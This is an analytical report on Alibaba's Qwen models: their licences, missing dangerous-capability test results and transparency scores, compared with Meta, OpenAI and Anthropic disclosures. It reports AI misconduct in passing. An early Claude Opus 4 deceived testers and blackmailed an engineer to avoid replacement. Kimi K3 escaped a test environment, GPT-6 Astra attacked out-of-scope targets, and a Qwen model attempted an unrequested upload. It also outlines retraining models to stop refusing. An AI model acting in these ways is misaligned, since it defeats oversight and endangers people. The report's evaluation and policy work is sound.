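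None of these rules mentions biological, chemical, nuclear or conventional weapons. Someone using Qwen to design a weapon would still break the page's general rule against using it to cause harm, and probably the rule on terrorism if that was the purpose. The omission is odd because Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier counts instructions for making weapons as violent content.

Alibaba treats cyberattacks similarly. The introduction to the prohibitions rules out bypassing security safeguards, but the specific list has no entry for hacking. Alibaba puts interfering with power grids, healthcare databases or voting machines further down, under "Recommendations for High-Risk Situations", although it words this as a prohibition.

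### What the licences restrict

The licence is the document most likely to bind someone who deploys Qwen without using Alibaba's servers. Alibaba has released Qwen under several licences, and their main conditions are commercial.

The Tongyi Qianwen licence, which came with the first Qwen models in 2023, allowed commercial use but required a separate licence for any product with more than 100 million monthly users. It also barred people from using Qwen or its output to improve other large language models. The licence required users to obey applicable laws but had no list of harmful uses like the one on the Model Governance page.

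Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.8-27B. It lets people use, change, share and sell the models. They have to pass on the licence and its notices and mark the files they change. The licence does not restrict how they use the models, as Stanford CRFM also notes.

Not every open Qwen model comes under these two licences. Qwen (2024) released Qwen2.5-3B under a research licence that doesn't permit commercial use.

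Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has its own licence, with a revenue condition. eWeek, citing other reports, says businesses that run a qualifying "model as a service" or "AI work assistant" need a separate licence if their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Forkast, a news site, gives the same threshold and says the licence has no explicit geographic restrictions.

The 12 months don't have to match a calendar year. If a company earned $43 million in one calendar year and $47 million in the next, but $55 million from July of the first year through June of the second, it would need a separate licence.

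This condition protects Alibaba's cloud business from large competitors but does little for safety, since a small group running scams with the model would never reach the threshold.

### Which rules apply to a downloaded model

| Rule | Qwen Chat user | Person running Qwen3 or Qwen3.8-27B | Person running Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law where they live | Binding | Binding | Binding |
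| Qwen Chat terms | Binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Model Governance prohibitions | Enforceable through the account | Probably not binding | Binding only if the licence includes them |
| Model licence | Doesn't apply | Apache 2.0, with no limits on use | Custom licence, with a revenue condition |
| Advice on a model card | Doesn't apply | Not binding | Not binding |

On the Model Governance page, Alibaba says it prohibits the listed uses of "Qwen products and service", a phrase that could include downloaded models. But most of the enforcement measures, such as removing content and limiting accounts, depend on Alibaba running the service.

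The page also mentions legal action, but using Qwen3 for a prohibited purpose doesn't breach Apache 2.0, so Alibaba would need a claim on other grounds. It might have one for misuse of the Qwen name, for example, because Apache 2.0 doesn't grant trademark rights. Police and regulators can also act against a fraudster or a stalker whatever the licence allows.

Alibaba can't easily restrict a model it has already released under Apache 2.0, because the licence's copyright permission is irrevocable. It could put a ban on weapons work in the licence for its next model, but people who already have Qwen3 could keep using it on the old terms. A ban would give Alibaba grounds to sue an offender it had identified, and might make companies with legal departments more careful, but it would be hard to enforce against anyone working in private. According to eWeek, Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads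 of Qwen models and over 300,000 modified versions made by other people. Under Apache 2.0, one of those people could train Qwen3.8-27B to stop refusing requests and publish the result without breaking the licence.

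## Has Alibaba reported tests for dangerous capabilities?

Alibaba appears to have published no scores from dangerous-capability tests of any Qwen model. The closest it has come is describing a finding from internal tests of Qwen4-Max, without giving any scores, and nobody outside the company can download that model. These tests matter because once someone has trained a downloaded Qwen model to stop refusing, the harm it can do depends on what it knows and how well it can act on that knowledge.

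### What a full result contains

A dangerous-capability result is most useful to outsiders when it has six parts. In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether its model would help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus:

1. Threat: a novice with no laboratory training tries to grow the virus.
2. Task: volunteers attempt a similar procedure with a harmless virus.
3. Baseline: 40 volunteers use only the internet, and another 40 also use the model.
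4. Score: 6 of the first group succeed (15%) and 9 of the second (22.5%).
5. Threshold: before the test, the developer decided to withhold the model if it raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.
6. Decision: the developer releases the model, withholds it or adds safeguards and tests again.

In a cyber test, the baseline might also be existing software for finding flaws, or the time a human specialist needs. Without a baseline, a success rate of 22.5% could mean that the model helped a lot or not at all.

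In the example, the model raised the success rate by 7.5 points, which is below the threshold. But the groups were small. With success rates *p₁* and *p₂* and *n* people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly:

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 40 people per group, that gives 7.5 ± 17 points, so the true effect could be from about a 10-point drop to a 25-point rise. The developer could truthfully report "no evidence of a significant increase", although the test could easily have missed a large one. With 400 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 13 points. The developer would then have evidence of an increase but still couldn't rule out an increase above its threshold. The developer therefore has to specify whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or to the top of the interval.

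Qwen2's harmfulness table reports a refusal test, which measures whether the model is willing to answer, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. General benchmarks for coding, science or tool use measure skill, but on ordinary tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists a rating of 2,056 for Qwen3-235B-A22B on CodeForces, a competitive programming site, which shows that the model can solve hard, self-contained problems. Breaking into a company's network also takes reconnaissance, patience and the ability to recover from mistakes, which programming contests test little.

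Low scores on general benchmarks can still rule out some dangers. A model that can barely write a working program won't be much help with a sophisticated cyberattack. As scores rise, only a direct test can provide this reassurance.

### What the Qwen documents contain

For each kind of test, the table lists terms to search for in the documents and the closest known material. None of the entries is a dangerous-capability result.

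| Type of test | Search terms | Closest material, Qwen to Qwen3 | Closest material, Qwen3.5 to Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | biological, pathogen, virology, CBRN | General science questions | Qwen4-Max: safety data, internal finding in words |
| Chemical | chemical weapon, nerve agent, synthesis, CBRN | General science questions | Qwen4-Max: safety data, demonstrations of molecule design |
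| Nuclear and radiological | nuclear, radiological, enrichment, CBRN | General science questions | Qwen4-Max: safety data |
| Cyber | exploit, vulnerability, malware, capture the flag | Programming benchmarks | Qwen4-Max: secure-code test, verdict of internal experts |
| Autonomy | self-replication, sabotage, oversight, shutdown | Tool-use benchmarks | Agent and computer-use benchmarks |
| Deception | deception, scheming, sandbagging, reward hacking | Qwen3: test of spotting false premises | Qwen3.8: note on blocking reward hacking in one coding test |

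CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The false-premise test, CounterFactQA, checks whether Qwen3 notices a false assumption in a question or invents an answer. It measures accuracy, so a model could do well on it and still mislead its users on purpose.

The strongest evidence that Alibaba has not reported tests for dangerous capabilities is for Qwen3, where Stanford CRFM's graders found no specific, quantified risk evaluation in the model's documents. For the three earlier generations, the known safety scores are Qwen2's harmful-response rates and the Qwen2.5 reward model's results, and neither measures what harm a model could help someone cause.

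The evidence is weaker from Qwen3.5 onwards because the main releases apparently have no general technical report to search, and a result could be on a Chinese-language page that few foreign readers have seen. A word search can also mislead. For example, searching the Qwen3 report for "safety" finds a data label unrelated to testing the finished model.

Alibaba has published plenty about skills relevant to tests for dangerous capabilities. Singh reports an Alzheimer's research experiment in which Qwen4-Max made 454 tool calls and 3,239 metric evaluations to design and optimise 24 candidate molecules. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* describes a 48-hour research session in which, according to Alibaba, the model discovered a coolant for computer chips, which an experiment then verified. Software that can search for a useful molecule might also help someone search for a poisonous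 one. A test of dangerous chemistry skills would show whether it does, and how much of the work the user would still have to do.

According to labindex, Alibaba also claims that Qwen3.7-Max can work autonomously for up to 35 hours and make more than 1,000 tool calls on one task. A safety evaluator would want to know what the model does during that time when it meets an obstacle, such as a file it doesn't have permission to open.

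Qwen3.5-Omni can imitate a voice from a sample that the user supplies. Han and colleagues present this as a way to customise the model's speech, but a fraudster could also use it to pose as someone's relative on the phone. The model is closed, so Alibaba can at least screen the samples. The report's headline results cover 215 audio and audio-visual tasks and benchmarks on understanding, reasoning and interaction.

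### The statements about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba said more about dangerous capabilities when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 than it had with any earlier release. But its statements mix three kinds of evidence.

The first is about how secure the model's own code is. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* says the model did better than its predecessor on a test of writing secure code. Singh reports that during training, Alibaba checked the model's programs for flaws such as code injection, where an attacker slips commands into a program's input. This work makes the model's code safer for ordinary customers, but it doesn't measure how well the model could attack someone else's program.

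Alibaba also says it designed the model to prevent responses that would help a user carry out a cyberattack, Mint reports.

Only the remaining statements are about capability. ABC Color quotes Alibaba as saying that its internal experts found the model substantially better at cyber defence and significantly safer against offensive use. These findings are somewhat in tension because attackers also need to find flaws. A model that is much better at finding them can probably also attack better, even if Alibaba removed training data about attacks. An exploit test, in which the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, would show how well Alibaba separated defensive from offensive skills.

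Kiến Thức reported the broadest statement, that there was no evidence the model could significantly increase users' ability to do dangerous tasks. This sounds like the conclusion of a test with a baseline, since an increase has to be measured against something. If so, Alibaba has run at least one real dangerous-capability evaluation. But as in the virus example, "no evidence" means little without the size of the test, and "significantly" could refer to a statistical test, a threshold or the experts' judgement.

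It is also unclear whether the testers left the model's refusals in place. If they did, the finding could mean that Qwen4-Max is able to help but refused. Refusals would be adequate for a closed model if they held up against jailbreak prompts, but they would offer little protection if the weights became public.

TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* quotes Alibaba's promise of smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon", and says that the company had not yet published a technical report or model card for Qwen4-Max. Smaller models are usually less capable, so if Qwen4-Max gave no significant help in tests with its refusals removed, that would be fairly good news about them too. The same result with refusals on would not be good news about them, because anyone could remove the smaller models' refusals.

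La Opinión says that nobody outside Alibaba has verified the safety evaluations.

### Qwen3's scores on the transparency index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI, 2025) gives the most systematic outside assessment of what Alibaba disclosed about risk. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, using a single flagship model for each company. Alibaba was included for the first time and was assessed on Qwen3.

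Twelve indicators, numbered 47 to 58, cover risks, mitigations and release. Alibaba scored 0 on all of them. The last column shows whether a developer could also earn the point by admitting that it had done nothing:

| No. | Indicator | What earns the point | Would an admission count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Risk taxonomy | A complete list of the risks considered | No |
| 48 | Risk evaluation | Precise results for most of those risks, published at release | No |
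| 49 | Reproducing the risk evaluation | Open-source code and prompts | No |
| 50 | Outside evaluation before release | The evaluators, the terms and any payment | Yes |
| 51 | Contracted risk evaluators | How many of each type | Yes |
| 52 | Mitigations | A complete list of those added in post-training | Yes |
| 53 | Purpose of the mitigations | The risk that each one addresses | Yes |
| 54 | Effect of the mitigations | Risk results before and after | Yes |
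| 55 | Reproducing the mitigation tests | Open-source code and prompts | Yes |
| 56 | Protection against theft | Specific steps to secure the weights | Yes |
| 57 | Release stages | The stages of the model's release | No |
| 58 | Risk thresholds | The harms scored, the scoring method and what triggers action | Yes |

On eight of the twelve indicators, Alibaba could have scored a point by saying, for example, that it had no outside evaluators or no thresholds. A 0 on these indicators means that the graders found no adequate statement either way, not that Alibaba did nothing. In its comment on the first indicator, Stanford CRFM mentions scattered references to general safety considerations, which weren't enough to count as a list of risks.

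The graders gave Alibaba a point for testing Qwen3's capabilities and publishing the results at release. The team could evidently run and document many tests, but the graders found no comparable tests for risk in the same documents.

According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the reports for Alibaba and five other companies, so it may have missed something that an employee would have pointed out. Anthropic was one of those five, so not submitting a report doesn't by itself mean that a company publishes little about safety.

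Alibaba scored 26 out of 100, according to *Do know about the AI transparency index*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community. A personal blog post isn't a strong source, but the figure fits Stanford's published results. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* places all four first-time companies, including Alibaba, in the bottom half, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the average at 40. If the total is right, Alibaba would have scored 34, above Meta's 31, had it disclosed that it had done nothing on eight of the indicators.

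The index also can't show whether a developer tested specifically for dangerous capabilities, because a refusal test can count as risk evaluation. Stanford CRFM's sample answer for risk evaluation uses HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and reports the share of attacks that got a harmful answer as 0.10 for cybersecurity and 0.12 for the design of bioweapons. Publishing a table like Qwen2's for Qwen3, along with a list of risks, might have earned Alibaba two of the twelve points.

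The harmful-response rates that the Qwen team published for Qwen3-4B probably couldn't have earned the risk-evaluation point, because they appeared months after Qwen3's release and covered one of its smallest models. The indicator on theft also doesn't suit Qwen3 well, since Alibaba releases the weights publicly. The scores are a year old, so they don't cover Qwen3.8 or the statements about Qwen4-Max.

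### Why the gap matters more for open weights

Alibaba can't recall or filter a downloaded copy of a model, so a mistake it discovers after launch is much harder to correct than one in a hosted model.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't intervene later. Suppose ten people a month use a model for serious cyberattacks. If the developer hosts the model, notices after three months and blocks nine in ten of them from then on, attackers would use it 63 times over three years, 30 before the fix and 33 after. With open weights, the total would be 360. These numbers are invented, and 360 is probably too high because attackers would move on to newer models.

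After users train away a model's refusals, its dangerous capabilities remain. Alibaba can limit these only before release, by filtering the training data or withholding the weights. Without results from dangerous-capability tests, outsiders can't judge whether Alibaba needed to do either.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. They also cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. So hackers do misuse open Chinese models, though this case doesn't show how much the model added to what they could already do.

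The main objection to this argument is that releasing another model changes little if attackers can already download one that is just as good. That was a strong objection for the first Qwen models, which were much weaker. It is less convincing for Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model ranked fifth overall and second among open models on one broad index of ability, so very few downloadable models could have served as a substitute. A capability test could settle the question by comparing the model with the best existing open model.

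Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. Ding and Anderson link the reduced offensive abilities of recent Chinese models to a government proposal to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping its best model closed, so withholding the weights isn't good evidence that a test result crossed some threshold.

### Can outsiders do the testing?

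Open weights arguably make Alibaba's own tests less necessary, because anyone can download Qwen3.8, remove its refusals and measure what it can do. With a closed model, outsiders usually have to work around refusals and filters they can't remove, so they may underestimate what the model can do. Independent results are also more credible than a developer's account of its own product.

There is some evidence that outsiders do this work. Promptfoo (2025), a company that sells testing software, published a security and safety evaluation of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 within about two months of its release, which shows that a third party can test a large Qwen model without Alibaba's help. But evaluating security and harmful content is different from measuring help with a weapon. A better precedent comes from another Chinese developer's model. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3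 broke out of a testing environment belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute. So government testers do examine advanced Chinese models, and their tests produce useful findings.

The first of two problems with outside tests is timing. Unless Alibaba gives testers early access, they can't start until the model is released, and by the time they find a serious capability, people who would misuse it may already have the model. Testers can still warn defenders, and their results could persuade Alibaba to withhold the next model, but they come too late to stop the release of the one they tested.

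Cost also limits independent testing. At one byte per parameter, the 2.4 trillion parameters of the downloadable Qwen3.8 take up 2.4 terabytes, which would fill thirty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. A biological test also needs volunteers or specialists, a laboratory and test material that is itself sensitive. A government institute can manage this, but most university groups would have to use smaller models or multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.8-27B is much easier to test, but its results wouldn't set an upper limit on what the larger model can do.

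### Could Alibaba have unpublished results?

Alibaba has probably run some tests for dangerous capabilities, at least on Qwen4-Max, since it describes internal evaluations of that model and has announced a finding about dangerous tasks.

For earlier models, the evidence is indirect. On its *Business integrity* page, Alibaba says that Qwen models were among the first to be certified at the enhanced level of China's national standard for generative AI safety. Certification presumably involved tests, but Alibaba doesn't give the results there, and the tests may have had little to do with weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a Chinese standard for generative AI safety, which may not be the same one. That standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports registration, testing and evaluation. A model could do well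 on tests of political and offensive content without anyone having checked its knowledge of pathogens.

The "Safety Evaluation Phase" heading on Alibaba's Model Governance page is weaker evidence still.

The more likely Alibaba is to publish a dangerous-capability test after running one, the more its silence suggests that it didn't test Qwen3.8. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alibaba ran such a test. If Alibaba would publish nine in ten such tests, its silence lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would publish only three in ten, the probability falls to about 41%.

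The lower publication rate seems more accurate, because Alibaba published harmful-response rates for Qwen3-4B months after releasing the model and reported its finding on Qwen4-Max without scores. The lack of a published result for Qwen3.8 is therefore only modest evidence that Alibaba didn't test it.

A developer might test a model and not publish the results because they are bad or because the details could help attackers, though a score and a threshold would reveal very little. Under the Chinese government's draft export rules, published evidence that a model is good at attacking networks could also cause Alibaba to lose its foreign customers. The same rules give the company a reason to announce that its model's offensive abilities are weak, which makes outside verification of the Qwen4-Max claims more important.

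## How do the reports compare with Western system cards?

The large Western developers usually publish more about safety than Alibaba does, and the gap is widest on dangerous capabilities. It is narrower on release thresholds, which Meta did not set in its main papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and on timing, because OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released important models before publishing a safety document for them.

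The fairest comparisons are between documents from the same period and, where possible, between open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can rely on filters and account bans, so its system card describes safeguards that Alibaba cannot apply to a downloaded copy of Qwen.

### 2023: Llama 2 and GPT-4

Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta published *Llama 2* in July 2023, two months before the first Qwen report. It is a good comparison because both are research papers about open-weight models of similar ability. Bai and colleagues reported that Qwen-14B beat the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on three of seven benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems, on which Qwen-14B scored 24.8 and the Llama 2 model scored 13.5.

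Meta tested its chat models on about 2,000 prompts written to draw out harmful answers. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it broke Meta's rules. Meta also had more than 350 people, including contractors and specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and election fraud, try to make the models produce harmful responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

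The first Qwen report has no matching entry. Bai and colleagues give no harmful-response rate and describe no red teaming.

Meta was also more specific about how harm affected training. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then combined them. For a prompt *p* and a response *g*, with *S* as the safety score and *H* as the helpfulness score, the combined reward was:

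$$R(g|p)=\begin{cases}S(g|p) & \text{if } p \text{ is a safety prompt or } S(g|p)<0.15\\ H(g|p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under Meta's scoring rule, a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, because its safety score is below the cut-off. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2 gets a higher reward, even if nobody has marked the prompt as a safety prompt. Meta reports that 89% of the responses the cut-off flagged on its own test set were unsafe, but that it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Readers can't tell from the Qwen report whether Qwen's reward model penalised harm at all.

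Alibaba may have done more than Meta to remove toxic text from its training data, but it disclosed less. Bai and colleagues scored Qwen's web text for offensive content as part of their filtering, but didn't report how much toxic text was left. Meta removed sites known to hold a lot of personal information and deliberately left toxic text in, partly so that people could use the model to detect hate speech. It reported that a classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents it sampled as probably toxic.

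Meta said very little about weapons. Its testers checked whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Meta called the findings "marginal" without giving a score. Alibaba disclosed about as much for Qwen4-Max three years later.

The Llama 2 paper reports that Meta delayed its 34-billion-parameter model because the company hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently. None of the four general Qwen reports gives a safety reason for holding back a model.

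OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is a less even comparison, since GPT-4 was closed and much more capable than Qwen-14B. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective. It didn't have the final version and couldn't fine-tune the model for the task, so this was weak evidence about what GPT-4 could be made to do.

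Some of OpenAI's numbers were also hard to interpret. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, which could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. OpenAI gave the actual rates for a standard set of prompts that tend to lead models into abusive text. GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Bai and colleagues compared Qwen with both models, but only on usefulness.

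### 2024: Llama 3

Meta and Alibaba both published their next papers in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues report, for each kind of safety test, how often the model gave a harmful response and how often it refused a harmless request. Yang and colleagues left refusals of harmless requests out of Qwen2's safety table. Meta used more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, whereas Qwen2's table is probably based on at most 210 per category.

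The Qwen2 table is better than Meta's Llama 3 comparison in one respect, because it names the rival models, GPT-4 and Mixtral. Anyone with the right prompts can therefore repeat the comparison. Meta gave Llama 3's competitors labels such as "Comp. 1", presented most of its rates in charts, and did not release the test prompts.

The reports and system cards differ more on tests of what the models could help people do. Meta ran a hacking study with 62 of its own employees, half experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. Each person first attempted a hacking exercise using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found no significant improvement in either group.

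Meta also studied whether Llama 3 helps people plan chemical and biological attacks. Pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to obtain, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3. Experts graded the plans, and Meta again found no significant benefit from the model.

These studies were small. With 31 people in each condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points. It may have been smaller in the hacking study, because Meta compared the same people with and without the model, but people also get better at such exercises with practice. So Llama 3 could have helped novices a fair amount without the study detecting it. Outsiders can make this criticism because Meta published the number of participants, which Alibaba hasn't done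 for its tests of Qwen4-Max.

Qwen2 has no dangerous-capability results to compare with Meta's. Meta's studies offer some indirect reassurance, though. Llama 3 405B was more than five times the size of Qwen2-72B and generally more capable, so if it gave attackers little help, Qwen2 probably did too. Alibaba couldn't have relied on this evidence when it released Qwen2 in June, because Meta's paper came out in July.

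The Qwen2 Technical Report says in its conclusion that safety and responsibility received extra attention in Qwen2. Its table of contents lists the safety section as starting on page 18 and the next section as starting on page 19.

### 2025: gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the closest Western match for Qwen3. OpenAI released them in August 2025, three months after the Qwen3 report. Like Qwen3, they are open-weight reasoning models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about half as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model.

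OpenAI assumed that somebody would retrain the model for harm, so it tried this itself before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*:

1. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests.
2. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web.
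3. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with other open-weight models.

Before testing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had defined a "High" level of capability in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who are trying to create a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and agreed that the retrained model hadn't reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b.

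The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes no comparable test of the model with its refusals removed, no threshold and no reason for the release. Alibaba had the training software and processors to run a smaller test of this kind, and it knew from the many modified versions of earlier Qwen models that users would retrain this one.

OpenAI's method also has limits. Its researchers could try only the training methods they thought of, and attackers will have better ones later. The method uses o3 as its baseline, so it also relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. OpenAI had three outside groups review the method and adopted many of their recommendations, but it ran the tests itself.

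Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss-120b with other open models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the existing open models came close to the retrained model without any special training. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not advance the abilities of open models by much. The comparison provides some evidence about Qwen3's biological knowledge, but a competitor published it, after Alibaba had released Qwen3's weights.

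If one developer releases a model without testing it, the next can point to that model and argue that its own adds little risk. This argument gets weaker each time a developer uses it, because small increases in risk may add up to a large one. Alibaba's silence about Qwen3 therefore affects other models too, since their developers use Qwen as part of the baseline when they decide what is safe to release.

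OpenAI also reports more than Alibaba about the other stages. It filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o, though like Alibaba it doesn't say how much text the filter removed. It gives results for several sets of harmful requests. When testers gave gpt-oss-120b jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, about 98% of its responses were safe. In Alibaba's later test, between 44% and 65% of Qwen3-4B's responses to harmful prompts were safe, depending on the mode and the judge. These figures don't show how much safer gpt-oss is, because the tests used different prompts and judges and Qwen3-4B is a far smaller model. OpenAI also published unfavorable results, which show that gpt-oss generally did worse than the closed o4-mini at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

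### 2025: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, about a week after the Qwen3 report came out. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* is about 120 pages long. Opus 4 is a closed model, so the parts of the card that cover hosted safeguards could have no equivalent for Qwen3. The Qwen3 report could still have included similar capability tests, since Anthropic ran many of its own on versions of the model without its usual refusals.

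In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group with only basic internet resources averaged 25% on the graders' scale, and a group that also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for each group. The difference is 38 points, with a margin of about 18 if Anthropic's margins are 95% intervals. If they are standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference is twice as wide and only just excludes zero.

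Anthropic's policy at the time required a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this level, and it applied the protections as a precaution. Most of these protections wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because they depend on the developer controlling access to the weights.

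The Qwen3 report has no comparable trial.

Anthropic also let outsiders test the model before release, while no general Qwen report names an outside tester. Anthropic's testers included British and American government institutes and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Apollo examined an early version and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it deceived its testers so often. Anthropic published that advice and said it had since reduced the problem through further training.

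The card contains some embarrassing details. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The company also disclosed that earlier versions had obeyed harmful instructions from developers too readily because it had accidentally left a safety dataset out of part of the training. The Qwen3 report doesn't disclose whether Qwen3's training included a safety dataset.

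### The documents side by side

"None" in this table means that the developer described nothing of the kind in that document. It doesn't mean that the developer did nothing.

| | Qwen (2023) | Llama 2 (2023) | Qwen2 (2024) | Llama 3 (2024) | Qwen3 (2025) | gpt-oss (2025) | Claude Opus 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Offensive text | Sites with much personal data; toxic text kept | Quality only | Adult, unsafe and personal-data sites | Safety labels, use unclear | Hazardous biology | General cleaning |
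| Safety training | SFT examples | SFT and a safety reward model | SFT and written principles | SFT and DPO | None | Reasoning about a safety policy | Human feedback and written principles |
| Harmful-response tests | None | About 2,000 prompts | Four categories, one model | Harmful responses and false refusals | None | Several sets, with jailbreaks | Harmful responses and false refusals |
| Outside testers | None | Contractors in the red team | None | Experts in the weapons study | None | Three groups reviewed the method | Apollo Research, two governments |
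| Dangerous capabilities | None | Weapons, in words only | None | Hacking and weapons studies | None | Tests after retraining for harm | Biology, cyber, autonomy |
| Thresholds | None | None | None | None | None | "High" level | ASL-3 and ASL-4 |
| Release decision | No safety reason | One size delayed | No safety reason | Judged low risk | No safety reason | Released as below "High" | Released with ASL-3 protections |

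Of the three Qwen reports in the table, Qwen2's comes closest to its Western counterpart because it includes a harmfulness test, though a small one. It covers safety training in much less detail than Meta's Llama 3 paper. The Qwen2 report has one short paragraph on the subject and a few passing mentions, while the Llama 3 paper has a section on safety fine-tuning that explains how Meta collected the data and mixed harmful prompts with borderline ones. A year later, Alibaba disclosed less about safety in the Qwen3 report than in Qwen2's, while OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing thresholds and explaining their decisions.

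Alibaba looks least unusual in the table's row on thresholds. Neither of Meta's papers gives any, and none of the developers of the table's open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 had said in advance which test result would stop a release.

### 2026: Qwen3.8, Qwen4-Max and their rivals

Alibaba's disclosures on Qwen4-Max are closer in kind to what Western companies publish. The announcement covers data filtering, safety training and dangerous capabilities, the last of which was missing from every general Qwen report. It lacks numbers, outside testers and thresholds.

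OpenAI's threshold for cyber capability lets customers see which finding led to which restriction on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, two days before it began releasing the model, OpenAI said that Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed but hasn't tied that choice to any test.

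According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a fully simulated environment, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula used above for Qwen2's safety table, about 20 runs per model would be enough to make this gap statistically significant.

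The matching entry for Qwen4-Max is the favourable verdict of Alibaba's own experts, which, as La Opinión notes, nobody has checked independently.

The closest thing to an outside result for Qwen3.8 came after its release. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said in October that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Cohere sells competing models, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The file's contents and the reason for the attempt would also matter, since a model might contact a Chinese server only because it had learned from code that does so.

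If Alibaba had published a system card describing how the model behaves when it can use tools, readers could check whether the company had seen this behaviour and how often. Government testers had access to Astra before customers did, whereas Cohere made its finding after the Qwen model was already available for anyone to run on their own files. But early access doesn't guarantee early disclosure. The British institute's figures became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

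Anthropic's 2026 documents also contain judgements in words. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is more informative than Kiến Thức's account of Alibaba's finding because it specifies that the safeguards were off, who might benefit and which threshold applied. Anthropic was also admitting something against its commercial interest, whereas Alibaba's statement favours its own product.

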